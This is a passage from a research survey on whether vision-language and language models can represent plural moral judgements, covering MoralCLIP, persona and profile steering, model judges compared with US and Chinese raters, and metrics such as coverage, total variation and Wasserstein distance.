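MoralCLIP uses explicitly moral values, the five original foundations of Moral Foundations Theory. One picture can involve several of them, so each foundation gets its own label of virtue, vice or neither. For example, a photograph of a soldier obeying an order to burn down a house might show both respect for authority and a serious failure of care.

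The method retrains CLIP with the loss

L = (1 − w) · L_CLIP + w · L_moral

where L_CLIP is the original loss, which pulls each picture towards its own caption, and w is the weight of the moral part. For a picture v and another picture's caption t, the moral part is the average of

( s(v, t) − m(v, t) )²

Here s is the similarity of their positions in CLIP's common space, scaled by a constant, and m is the target set by their moral labels:

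m(v, t) = 2 · (number of labels they share) / (number of labels that either has) − 1

If the picture has the labels care and loyalty, and the caption has care, loyalty and authority, they share two of three labels and m is 0.33. If they share only one of three, m is −0.33. The value is 1 when the labels are identical and −1 when none are shared. Training therefore moves two items closer together when they share a larger proportion of their moral labels, even if their content is quite different.

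*MoralCLIP* starts with the Socio-Moral Image Database, which has 2,941 photographs and more than 820,000 ratings from 2,716 people. It converts the average ratings into labels, counting averages below 2.5 as vice and those above 3.5 as virtue. A photograph that half the raters praised and half condemned would average about 3 and count as neither. Dropping photographs with no clear label on any moral foundation leaves 2,401. A classifier trained on those photographs then labelled another 12,599 images, which make up 84 per cent of the final 15,000.

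The researchers tested whether the model could find morally similar items. They used mean average precision, which is high when relevant items appear near the top of a ranked list. They counted an item as relevant if it shared at least one label with the query.

| Search | CLIP | MoralCLIP, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Picture to picture | 42.1% | 71.7% |
| Text to text | 38.7% | 61.8% |
| Picture to text | 39.8% | 64.4% |
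| Text to picture | 39.9% | 66.8% |

Training on the same pictures and captions without the moral loss raised picture-to-picture precision only to 43.0 per cent in the basic version, so most of the gain came from the labels. The labels are much less certain. Twelve students labelled a sample of 200 images, with three students labelling each image, and the researchers excluded one student whose answers hardly varied. In the next table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

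| Foundation | Agreement between people | Agreement between the classifier and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Fairness | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Authority | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Purity | 0.40 | 0.22 |

*MoralCLIP* presents these results as support for the classifier, which is reasonable for care. But for authority the classifier did no better than chance, and people barely agreed about fairness. A model trained on these labels may separate the foundations clearly, but not in the way people would.

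Even with perfect labels, MoralCLIP would learn which values a picture contains but not which should take priority. It could place the photograph of the soldier near other scenes of harmful obedience, but it could not determine whether he should have refused. The model keeps values separate, but its labels average different people's ratings. *MoralCLIP* acknowledges that this averaging erases cultural differences, and that keeping them would require several conflicting labels for the same picture.

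### Reversing a priority inside a model

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) studied which value prevails when two conflict, using only text. They used language models to write and check 12,000 dilemmas, each of which set two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. They trained small Llama models to put one value first, then tried to reverse the priority by editing the models' weights.

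Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives a "task vector", the total change that training made. Reversing the whole vector produced unusable output, because it also undid what the model had learned about answering in the required format. Agarwal and Choudhury estimated this format learning by averaging the changes in two models trained on opposite priorities, removed it from the task vector, and reversed what was left. For the larger model, this kept at least 97 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary training in every case except one value pair in Hindi, where it kept 85 per cent.

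They also tried to chain priorities by combining vectors. If one vector puts honesty above justice and another puts justice above autonomy, the combination might produce a model that puts honesty above autonomy. The results were close to random. The vectors were nearly at right angles, so the model had apparently learned each pair as a separate skill rather than as part of a single ranking. If the same were true of image models, a developer with six criteria, as in LIVS, would have to train 15 pairs separately, with no guarantee that the resulting priorities would be consistent.

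## Can a model be steered to a group's moral view, or judge on its behalf?

Naming a group in a prompt easily changes a model's verdicts, but few studies check whether the new verdicts match those of the group's members. The most thorough test on images used model judges, which rate outputs in place of people. The judges couldn't reproduce US raters' low ratings of many Chinese scenes, whatever persona or examples they were given. That test covered food, clothes and buildings, so there is even less evidence about moral judgements of images.

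### Movement is not fidelity

Suppose 60 per cent of professional musicians would call reading at a concert wrong. A model answers "wrong" in 20 per cent of runs by default, and in 95 per cent when told to answer as a professional musician. The instruction has a large effect, but it overshoots the target. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the improvement as

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

Here P_H is the distribution of the group's real answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without the instruction, P_g is its distribution with the instruction, and D is a distance between distributions. With only two possible answers, D can simply be the difference between the shares answering "wrong". The musician prompt then scores 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. A prompt that moved the model only to 55 per cent would score 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

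Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the instruction and including questions on which the group hardly differs from other people. If musicians and non-musicians agree that stealing a coat from the cloakroom is wrong, the instruction shouldn't change the model's answer, but a model that relies on a stereotype may invent a difference.

Measuring the opposing view also helps show whether steering worked. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Vectors built for two competing ethical frameworks moved both frameworks' scores in the same direction, whereas written instructions were selective. A researcher who measured only the intended framework's score could have mistaken the vectors' effect for successful steering.

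### Four ways to steer

The simplest method is to give the model a persona, a short description of whom it should answer as. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gives language models one persona that stresses care and fairness and another that stresses loyalty, authority and purity, then checks whether their answers to a moral questionnaire move in the expected direction. A model that fails this check isn't steerable by prompt, but a model that passes may still answer differently from real members of the group.

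A persona may also work better for some groups than others. *NepPlural* (2026) uses questions about migration to compare personas close to Western defaults with Nepali personas that put family or nation first. The two sets also differ in motive and emotion, so researchers couldn't attribute a gap between them to values alone. When a question includes a picture, a model might answer for the people shown instead of the people named in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by changing who appears in the picture and checking whether the model's answers change as real raters' answers do.

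Giving the model examples of a group's judgements provides better evidence of the group's views than a label for the group. The natural control is to replace the examples with another group's judgements. If the model's answers barely change, the examples may have taught it how to use the scale but not what the group thinks.

A written value profile describes what people care about instead of who they are. Ryan and colleagues generate one from a user's earlier choices. A good profile should predict a person's new judgements better than her demographics or somebody else's profile would. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a text dataset that pairs scenarios with values. One example pairs stealing food to feed orphans with the right to life, and the task is to decide whether the value supports the action. When the study steers towards a demographic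 group, its target is only the group's majority view.

Developers can also train models on profiles. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) trains a model to predict labels for groups of people who share values, and aims for calibrated predictions within each group. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance that a person with a certain outlook would call a joke offensive, about 70 per cent of people with that outlook should do so. Developers should check calibration on people and questions outside the training data. The model also needs information about a new user's values, which can come from her own explanation, a list of values she selects, or sociocultural descriptors. Descriptors bring back the risk of stereotyping.

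### Choosing a response from a moral profile

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, used numerical profiles to choose between chatbot responses to moral questions from Reddit. A profile sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each question had at least two responses. The study covered only text and didn't train a model.

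A language model first scores every response on each value, with five similar scored questions as a guide. A fixed formula then selects the response whose scores are closest to the profile:

distance = √[ (score₁ − target₁)² + … + (score₆ − target₆)² ]

For example, if only care and authority are scored, response A might get 1 and 0.33, and response B 0.33 and 0.83. For a profile of 0.5 on care and 1 on authority, the distances are 0.84 for A and 0.24 for B, so the system selects B. For a profile of 1 and 0.5, the distances are 0.17 and 0.75, so it selects A. The model never chooses directly, which should reduce the influence of its own preferences.

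Adams and colleagues compared this method with putting the profile into the prompt. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a method chose the response whose human labels were closest to the profile. Choosing at random gives 50% accuracy on questions with two responses. The second dataset in the table covers qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity.

| Data | Model | Profile in the prompt | Scores and distance |
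|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Qualities of the response | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Qualities of the response | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Two baselines that ignored the profile, an uninstructed language model and a reward model, did about as well as random choice. Kaleido, an earlier model built to judge how values apply to a situation, did only slightly better than random across profiles with different numbers of values. Adding examples of correct choices to the prompt didn't help. The scoring method is therefore the best of those tested, but its advantage on moral questions is small. Using a much larger model added 9.4 points on the second dataset but only 0.8 on the moral one.

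The moral labels may be part of the reason. Three crowdworkers had linked each response to moral rules and marked whether it agreed with them. Adams and colleagues added up these marks so that opposing ones cancelled out. A disputed response can therefore get the same care score, 0.5, as a response that has nothing to do with care.

The profiles also don't distinguish how much someone values care from how much care a response should show. With a target of 0.5, a response that scores 1 is as far off as one that scores 0, although someone who gives care moderate importance would rarely object to extra kindness. The researchers generated the profiles themselves and left user studies to future work. Their results show some control over a model's choices, but not that the model can judge on behalf of any real group.

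### Two groups of raters with different standards

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with two groups of real people. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 generated images, each with a question to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the images show American scenes and half mainland Chinese ones, with food, fashion and architecture in both. The same subject can have different associations in the two places. For example, people in the United States often associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in mainland China it has a reputation for being fresh and reliable.

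Five US and five mainland Chinese raters scored every image. Raters within each pool agreed closely, at 0.86 for the US raters and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two pools' average ratings was −0.12, so one pool's rating of a picture barely helped predict the other's. The pools' ratings differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food. Both pools recognised which culture each picture belonged to, so they were disagreeing about its merits.

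The study's ten raters were all between 24 and 30 and knew both cultures well, so they can't represent the two countries. Lee and colleagues also chose many of the items because the pools disagreed on them. Even so, on 266 of the 626 items, both pools rated the picture high or both rated it low.

The six judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash. Each rated every picture with ten prompts in English or Chinese, some neutral and some with an American or Chinese persona.

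Lee and colleagues call the first failure one of calibration. The judges gave a 1 or 2, the bottom of the scale, in only 6 to 16 per cent of their ratings. The US raters' consensus was 2 or lower for 213 pictures, but the judges rated these pictures that low only 10 to 24 per cent of the time.

The second failure is one of orientation, meaning the judges default to one culture's norm. On Chinese scenes, their ratings differed from those of US raters by 1.83 points on average and from those of Chinese raters by 0.94. On American scenes, they were slightly closer to the US raters, differing by 0.87 points, compared with 1.10 for the Chinese raters. Models from US and Chinese developers showed the same pattern, though the US models leaned slightly less towards the Chinese raters.

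The first failure could explain much of the second. If US raters give a meal 1.5 and Chinese raters give it 4, a judge that gives everything a 4 will match the Chinese raters perfectly on that meal, even if it has learned nothing about Chinese taste. The published averages imply that each pool gave scenes from its own culture higher scores than the other pool did, so a judge that scores generously would be closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese scenes and to the US raters on American ones. The judges showed this pattern, and showed it again on 60 real photographs, where they leaned towards US raters by 0.39 points on American scenes and towards Chinese raters by 0.18 points on Chinese scenes.

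Lee and colleagues acknowledge that which way the judges lean depends on which pool is more permissive, but they argue that a cultural default remains. Their best evidence is that every judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's than with the US pool's. Using a narrower range of numbers doesn't by itself change a correlation, so some difference in orientation is plausible. Its size is hard to estimate because the judges avoid low ratings.

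### What personas and examples changed

Personas reduced both failures slightly. With the most effective American persona, the judges gave low ratings to 22 to 27 per cent of the pictures that US raters disliked. Lee and colleagues measured each judge's orientation on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' consensus) to +1 (the US raters' consensus).

| Condition, Chinese scenes only | Average position |
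|---|---|
| All prompts, without examples | −0.35 |
| American persona | −0.20 |
| Examples added to all prompts | −0.44 to −0.40 |
| American persona with examples | −0.37 to −0.30 |

Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint with an American persona, reaching +0.13, and it fell back when examples were added. A more detailed persona or a different prompt language made almost no difference. On Chinese scenes, the best combination of judge, persona and language still gave ratings 1.26 points away from those of US raters, while the best match to Chinese raters was 0.68 points away.

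Every judge saw five example pictures with human ratings, one for each point on the scale. Although these included pictures rated 1 and 2, the share of low ratings for Chinese scenes didn't rise. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Replacing US raters' examples with Chinese raters' examples moved the average position by at most 0.04, so the judges learned almost nothing about whose standards to apply. Five examples may be too few, especially since the two groups of raters agreed on many pictures. The experiment doesn't rule out that dozens of examples, or training on them, would work better.

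### How far does this apply to morality?

None of VOIR DIRE's three categories is about right and wrong. Clothing can raise moral questions, such as whether an outfit is modest, but a low rating for a convenience-store meal isn't a moral objection. The models' reluctance to give low ratings may also not extend to moral judgments, because models often readily call an action wrong, as they did in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

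If this avoidance of low scores did carry over to moral questions, it would matter more, because if a judge rarely went below 3 on a moral acceptability scale, its scores would not show that a group condemns something. Members of each group would probably also agree less with each other about morality than these raters did about food. In DIVE, where people judged harm, even the most cohesive group's agreement was only 0.33. The main lesson for moral judgement is therefore to compare a judge with each group separately, as Lee and colleagues recommend, because a single figure for "agreement with humans" doesn't show which humans the judge agrees with.

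### Stories that keep returning to care

In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues (2025) studied images and moral values directly, without training a model. They selected 59 photographs from the Socio-Moral Image Database and collected about 456 short stories that people wrote about them. The writers also completed a moral questionnaire. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, then wrote as many stories about each photograph as people had.

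The researchers measured each story's moral content with a list of 4,636 morally relevant words, and with a second method that compares the story's overall meaning with those words. People's stories were fairly balanced across care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, while GPT-4o's stories concentrated on care.

Rezapour and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a human writer's moral profile, either as five scores or as answers to the 30 questions. This reduced the imbalance only slightly. On one measure of similarity to people's stories, GPT-4o scored 0.675 without a profile and between 0.673 and 0.686 with one. The study's example profile helps explain the small effect, because its scores range only from 4 to 4.5 out of 5 and so give the model little reason to favour one value over another.

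In a stronger test, the researchers used extreme profiles, with one value set to 5 and the other four to 0. Care remained too prominent even when authority or purity was the only value above 0. This is good evidence that instructions didn't remove GPT-4o's default emphasis on care, although the size of the bias depends on the measure. For example, a story about a soldier who protects his comrades is partly about loyalty, but words such as "protect" may count towards care.

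The study tested only one model, and newer models may follow a profile better. It also measured which values the stories emphasised, not which actions the stories presented as right, so a model could write about care in every story and still reach different verdicts for different groups.

### Would a steerable model also voice prejudice?

A model that can answer for any group can also answer for a bigoted one, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people with malicious aims could use methods like theirs. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) showed how a political persona can influence decisions about other people. They selected 400 politically extreme personas for each model and had the models classify hateful content, including 458 memes that combine pictures and text.

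Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the largest vision-language model tested, classified 72 per cent of the memes correctly without a persona and 71 per cent with one. But it flagged 53 per cent of the memes as hateful when given economically left-wing, socially libertarian personas, and 45 per cent when given right-wing libertarian ones. On political text, models tended to defend the persona's own side and play down harm to its opponents.

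Civelli and colleagues didn't compare the personas with real partisans, so the models' responses may have reflected a stereotype. But if real partisans do discount attacks on their opponents, making the personas more accurate would correct any stereotyping and still leave that prejudice in place.

Developers could limit steering by ruling out certain values or groups as targets. Current models already resist some instructions, as GPT-4o did when it kept writing about care. But nobody chose that limit on moral grounds, and it also weakens ordinary concerns about authority or purity. Adams and colleagues found that models steered by prompts had trouble matching a profile with every value at zero, while their scoring method was much less affected. Their method therefore steers better, but it also removes an accidental safeguard. They call for research on preventing misuse but didn't test any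 limits themselves.

Someone would also have to decide which moral views are off limits, and that decision would again impose a single moral judgment on groups that disagree. It is easier to defend restricting how a model uses a group's views than restricting which views it can represent. For example, a model could explain how a hostile group sees a picture without applying that group's standards to decide which posts a website removes.

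Another reply is that a model can represent a view without endorsing it. It can write "many people in this group would object to the picture" instead of "this picture is wrong." This works for written answers, but if a model judge returns only a score, such as 2, readers can't tell whose opinion the score reflects. If a developer trains another model on that score, the opinion becomes part of the reward. None of the experiments described here compared attributed answers with answers in the group's own voice, so the benefit of attribution is untested.

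A model can also show several views together. *Labels have Human Values* suggests generating a prediction for each of the most common value perspectives in the training data. Readers would still see a prejudiced view, but they could compare it with others. This approach has had some testing in text. Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works found four that checked a range of views against human evidence for a general population, but none that did so for particular countries or subgroups.

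Showing several views helps only if each one is accurate. The two pools of raters in *Jury Duty* were 2.16 points apart on Chinese scenes, while the judges' closest imitation of the US raters was off by 1.26 points. A panel of American and Chinese personas would therefore probably have made the disagreement look much smaller than it was.

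## How can we tell whether a model represents plural moral judgements?

A model can list views that nobody holds, act out a stereotype of a group, or give random answers that look like disagreement. Researchers can detect these failures only by comparing the model with real people, and each form of pluralism needs a different comparison. Most of the tests come from work on text, and many image datasets have too few raters per picture for the most demanding test.

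### What each claim needs

For Overton pluralism, the reference is a set of views that people support or consider defensible. In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani score a model's list of views with two fractions:

coverage = (held views that the model gives) / (all views that people hold)

validity = (held views that the model gives) / (all views that the model gives)

Suppose some people who see the concert photograph think reading there is fine, some think it is rude, and others think it is impractical. A model replies that it could be fine, rude, illegal or dangerous. Its coverage is 2/3 because it includes two of the three views people hold, and its validity is 2/4 because people hold only two of the four views it lists. A test of coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many opinions as possible. Someone also has to merge paraphrases, so that "bad manners" and "disrespectful"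 don't count as two views.

Researchers can test steerable pluralism by checking whether an instruction that names a group brings the model closer to that group's real answers, as in the example of the professional musicians. But an instruction can also name a value, such as "consider only whether anyone gets hurt". No population has answered with that instruction, so researchers need other evidence, perhaps people's ratings of whether each of the model's verdicts follows from the value.

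A test of distributional pluralism measures how far the model's share for each answer is from the share of people who give that answer. Success on one test of pluralism doesn't guarantee success on another. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews, found that covering a range of topics didn't guarantee covering them as often as people do.

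### Do people find their own view in the answer?

The most direct test of coverage is to ask people how well a model's answers represent their views. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The benchmark has 60 contested questions, all in text, and each person answered three. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

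The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. They counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the model's answer at least 4 on average. They found six groups on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 per cent, and a mixed position, held by 5 per cent, would cover two of the six views and score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the share of people who hold it, so the same answer would score 0.66.

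The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Covering exactly one view per question would give 0.17, and combining the best answers from all eight models would give 0.69. On the weighted score the models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 they would have got by always satisfying only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

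They also compared their scores with an earlier measure of political slant. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, although with only seven models this is weak evidence. The pattern is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. About 60 people answered each question, so a group containing 5 per cent of them has about three members, and one person can decide whether the benchmark counts the group's view as covered. The score also does not include validity, so it does not directly penalise a model for adding opinions that nobody holds.

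*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its reference views from natural online discussions, which it breaks into separate claims. Language models covered fewer of these claims once a user had revealed her own belief. A model that lists several views for a user who hasn't stated a belief may drop some of them for one who has, so a test should include both cases.

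### How far is the model from the people?

To test distributional pluralism, write P(k) for the share of people who give answer k and Q(k) for the model's share. Total variation distance is

TV = ½ · ( |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … )

One measure is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution of answers to match people's. It runs from 0, when the model gives each answer as often as people do, to 1, when they have no answers in common.

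Total variation ignores the order of the answers, which matters for ratings. Wasserstein distance takes it into account. Write F(k) for the share of ratings at k or below. On a scale from 1 to 5,

W = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + |F_P(2) − F_Q(2)| + |F_P(3) − F_Q(3)| + |F_P(4) − F_Q(4)|

This is the average number of points by which the model's ratings would have to move.

Cross-entropy against the vote shares is the soft-label loss, extended to any number of answers:

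CE = −[ P(1) · log Q(1) + P(2) · log Q(2) + … ]

It is lowest when the model's shares equal the people's. Even then it isn't zero, because the people themselves disagree.

Suppose people rate the acceptability of reading at the concert, and three models do the same.

| Source of ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | TV | Wasserstein | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
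| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.89 |

The majority label is 4, and each model's most common answer is also 4, so all three models would get a perfect score on a test of accuracy against the majority label. But 30 per cent of people rate the action 1 or 2, and Model C does so only 10 per cent of the time.

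Models A and B both misplace a tenth of the ratings. Model A moves them from 1 to 2, while Model B moves them from 1 to 5, from strong condemnation to full approval. Total variation scores these errors equally. Wasserstein distance counts Model B's as four times as large, and cross-entropy gives Model B a slightly better score. For moral ratings, Wasserstein distance is usually a better choice than the other two, though it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. The step from 2 to 3, where an action stops being wrong, may matter more to people than the step from 4 to 5.

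The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a minority's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's answers split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across three options, and the model's split 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Cross-entropy is infinite here because it includes the logarithm of zero. A zero may also be due to chance. A model that gives an answer 10 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of not giving it in ten runs, so researchers need many more than ten.

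Many studies report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two and is always finite. Others report its square root, Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

### Errors that cancel

The distance between a model's predicted answers and those of the whole population can be zero even when the model is wrong about every group. In the earlier example of regular concertgoers and everyone else, the model that swapped the two groups' shares had a total variation distance of 0 for the pooled population but 0.6 within each group. When two groups of equal size choose answer A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, pooling also hides errors other than this swap.

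| Model's error | Predicted share for A, first group | Predicted share for A, second group | Pooled distance | Distance in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the groups | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Flattens the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The third model has the smallest distance within each group, but it is a caricature because it omits the fifth of each group that disagrees with the rest. Researchers should therefore report the distance for each group and check whether the gap between groups is the right size. Lee and colleagues address the first of these by advising that model judges be compared with each pool of raters separately.

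Averaging the group distances can also hide errors. If the average gives every person equal weight, a model can do badly on a group that makes up a tenth of the population and still score well. Giving every group equal weight or reporting the worst group's distance would show the failure, but small groups have the least reliable data.

### How many raters does a distribution need?

The people in a dataset are a sample, so their vote share is only an estimate. If a fraction p of the population would answer "wrong" and n randomly chosen raters vote, the standard error of the share is

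√( p(1 − p) / n )

When a population is evenly split, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.29 with 3 raters and 0.10 with 25. Three raters drawn from that population will all agree a quarter of the time, making the picture they rated look uncontroversial.

Sampling error also makes accurate models look worse than they are. Even if a model exactly predicts the share of the population that gives each answer, its measured distance from a small sample will still be above zero. The table gives the average total variation distance for such a model, first for an even yes-or-no split and then for a five-point scale on which every rating is equally common.

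| Raters per picture | Dataset with about this many | Standard error, even split | Perfect model's distance, two answers | Perfect model's distance, five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | MM-SCALE | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 5 | NormLens | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 25 | None of those described here | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 32 | DIVE | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With three raters on a five-point scale, a perfect model could appear to misplace half of the ratings. Adding more pictures doesn't help, because distances can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel. Neither NormLens nor MM-SCALE, by Park and colleagues, can show whether a model matches how the population divides on any one picture.

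Even three votes per picture could show which of two models predicts votes better. Cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the votes, so its sampling errors cancel over thousands of pictures. But the comparison wouldn't show how close the better model is to perfect. To measure that, researchers would need to know how much the population disagrees, which so few votes tend to understate.

DIVE is the best of these image datasets for distributional tests, at least for its raters as a whole, but each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per picture, which brings the standard error for an evenly split group back up to 0.20. These formulas also assume random samples. Adding raters from the same website makes the estimate more precise without making it representative of a country.

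### Other people as a yardstick

Even a perfect model has a distance above zero, so researchers need to know what a good score would be. They can randomly divide the raters into two halves, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat with different divisions. These distances show how closely one sample of people predicts another from the same population.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) did this with labels for political text. The table gives the total variation for the paper's detailed labels and for broader categories.

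| Comparison | Detailed labels | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| People and other people | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Several models together and people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Random labels and people | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The models' distance of 0.49 was only slightly larger than the distance between people. On the detailed labels, the models closed 87 per cent of the gap between random labels and the human level, but on the broad categories they closed only 68 per cent. The human level therefore depends on how finely the labels divide the answers, and a model can look almost human partly because the human comparison is noisy.

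The samples must also be the same size. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a book-review benchmark that compares a model's output with an equally large held-out sample of human reviews. If researchers compared a model with all 32 of a picture's raters, but split the raters into two groups of 16 to compare people with each other, the people would look worse only because their samples were smaller.

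A model can also beat the human level just because its answer contains no sampling error. If opinion on a DIVE picture were evenly split between "harmful" and "not harmful", two halves of 16 raters each would differ by 0.14 on average. A model that reported 50 per cent would differ from either half by only 0.10 on average.

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied a distributional test to moral judgement. The study covers morality and plurality, but uses only text and doesn't train a model. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer had refused to pay for a brother's graduate degree.

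Language models have been trained on a lot of Reddit text, so they might have memorised the verdicts. To reduce this risk, the researchers used posts from the second half of 2024 and rewrote them with GPT-4o-mini. They then used the same model to check three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept the 7.2 per cent that it never identified as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgement classes the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and includes a reason.

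They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Their measure was

Δ = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers "acceptable" |

With two possible answers, this measure equals total variation distance. Its average over all the dilemmas was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for a panel that drew on ten models. Giving the models the ages and genders of forum users didn't improve on the best models' results.

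The models did well when people agreed, but the distance grew as consensus fell. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, it reached 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. With 32 judgements on each side, sampling error would account for no more than about 0.10 of this. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A person who asked about a hard dilemma would therefore tend to hear only one side, even though the forum is divided.

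The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. Russo and colleagues used a language model to find the values in each reason and sorted them into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving the model a profile of values for each answer. They drew a few values at random, weighted by how often people mention them when discussing that topic, and told the model to judge by them. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08. Profiles made from the categories of Moral Foundations Theory didn't help, which suggests that the list of values matters a lot. But the researchers used all the human reasons in the dataset to estimate how often people mention each value,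 so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

The reference population is people who chose to comment on a single forum and could often read others' verdicts first. The models are also old, since the newest came out around the start of 2025.

### Random answers can look plural

A model can easily give varied answers without knowing anything about people. For example, it could ignore the dilemma and answer "acceptable" exactly half the time. The Reddit dilemmas are spread almost evenly from a 50–50 split to full agreement, so this model's average distance would be about 0.25, the same as that of the GPT models.

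The random model would be about 0.05 from people on the most divided dilemmas and about 0.45 on those where nearly everyone agreed, whereas the real models did best where people agreed. An average over all the dilemmas doesn't show this difference. The value profiles reduced the distance on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05, but random answers would do as well there, so this result alone doesn't show that the model represented the reasons people disagreed. The profiles must have done more than add randomness, though, because random answers couldn't bring the overall average down to 0.08.

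Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words, has the same effect. All ten models were closer to people at a temperature of 1 than at 0. GPT-4o-mini's distance from people fell from 0.34 to 0.25 without any new training on moral disagreement.

Researchers should report how well a random model would do. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of how models choose words such as "this" and "that" for objects in pictures, one small model matched people's choices less closely than a uniform guess did in every language. A test also needs items on which people agree, because a model that spreads its answers on those items as well as on disputed ones isn't tracking disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026), a text benchmark of human harm judgements, includes some unambiguously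 harmful prompts alongside disputed ones.

A vision-language model's moral judgements may also vary because it can't tell what a picture shows. If it can't make out whether the people in a photograph are at a concert or in a waiting room, it may alternate between "wrong" and "okay". Its answers could then match a 50–50 split among raters who all saw the scene clearly but disagreed about manners. To distinguish uncertainty about the scene from moral disagreement, researchers could ask the model factual questions about the picture, or check whether its answers vary more on the pictures that divide people.

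How researchers obtain the model's shares also matters. They can read the probability the model gives each possible first word, sample many answers, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would say "wrong". A model may estimate the percentage well and still give the same verdict every time it answers for itself. A user who asks for its opinion would then never see the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani add that matching how often people give each answer doesn't show that a model has found their reasons.

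### Which claims have researchers tested?

Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature into a grid by form of pluralism and by whose judgements define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both clearly enough to include. Some appear in more than one cell.

| Form of pluralism | General population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
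| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The two empty Overton cells matter most, because a model could pass a national test of coverage while leaving out every view that is common mainly within a group such as recent immigrants. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views on the same question they find defensible, and giving a model no credit for a stereotypical view unless the group's members support it. The third empty cell matters less, because steering usually requires a specific perspective and "the general population" hardly counts as one.

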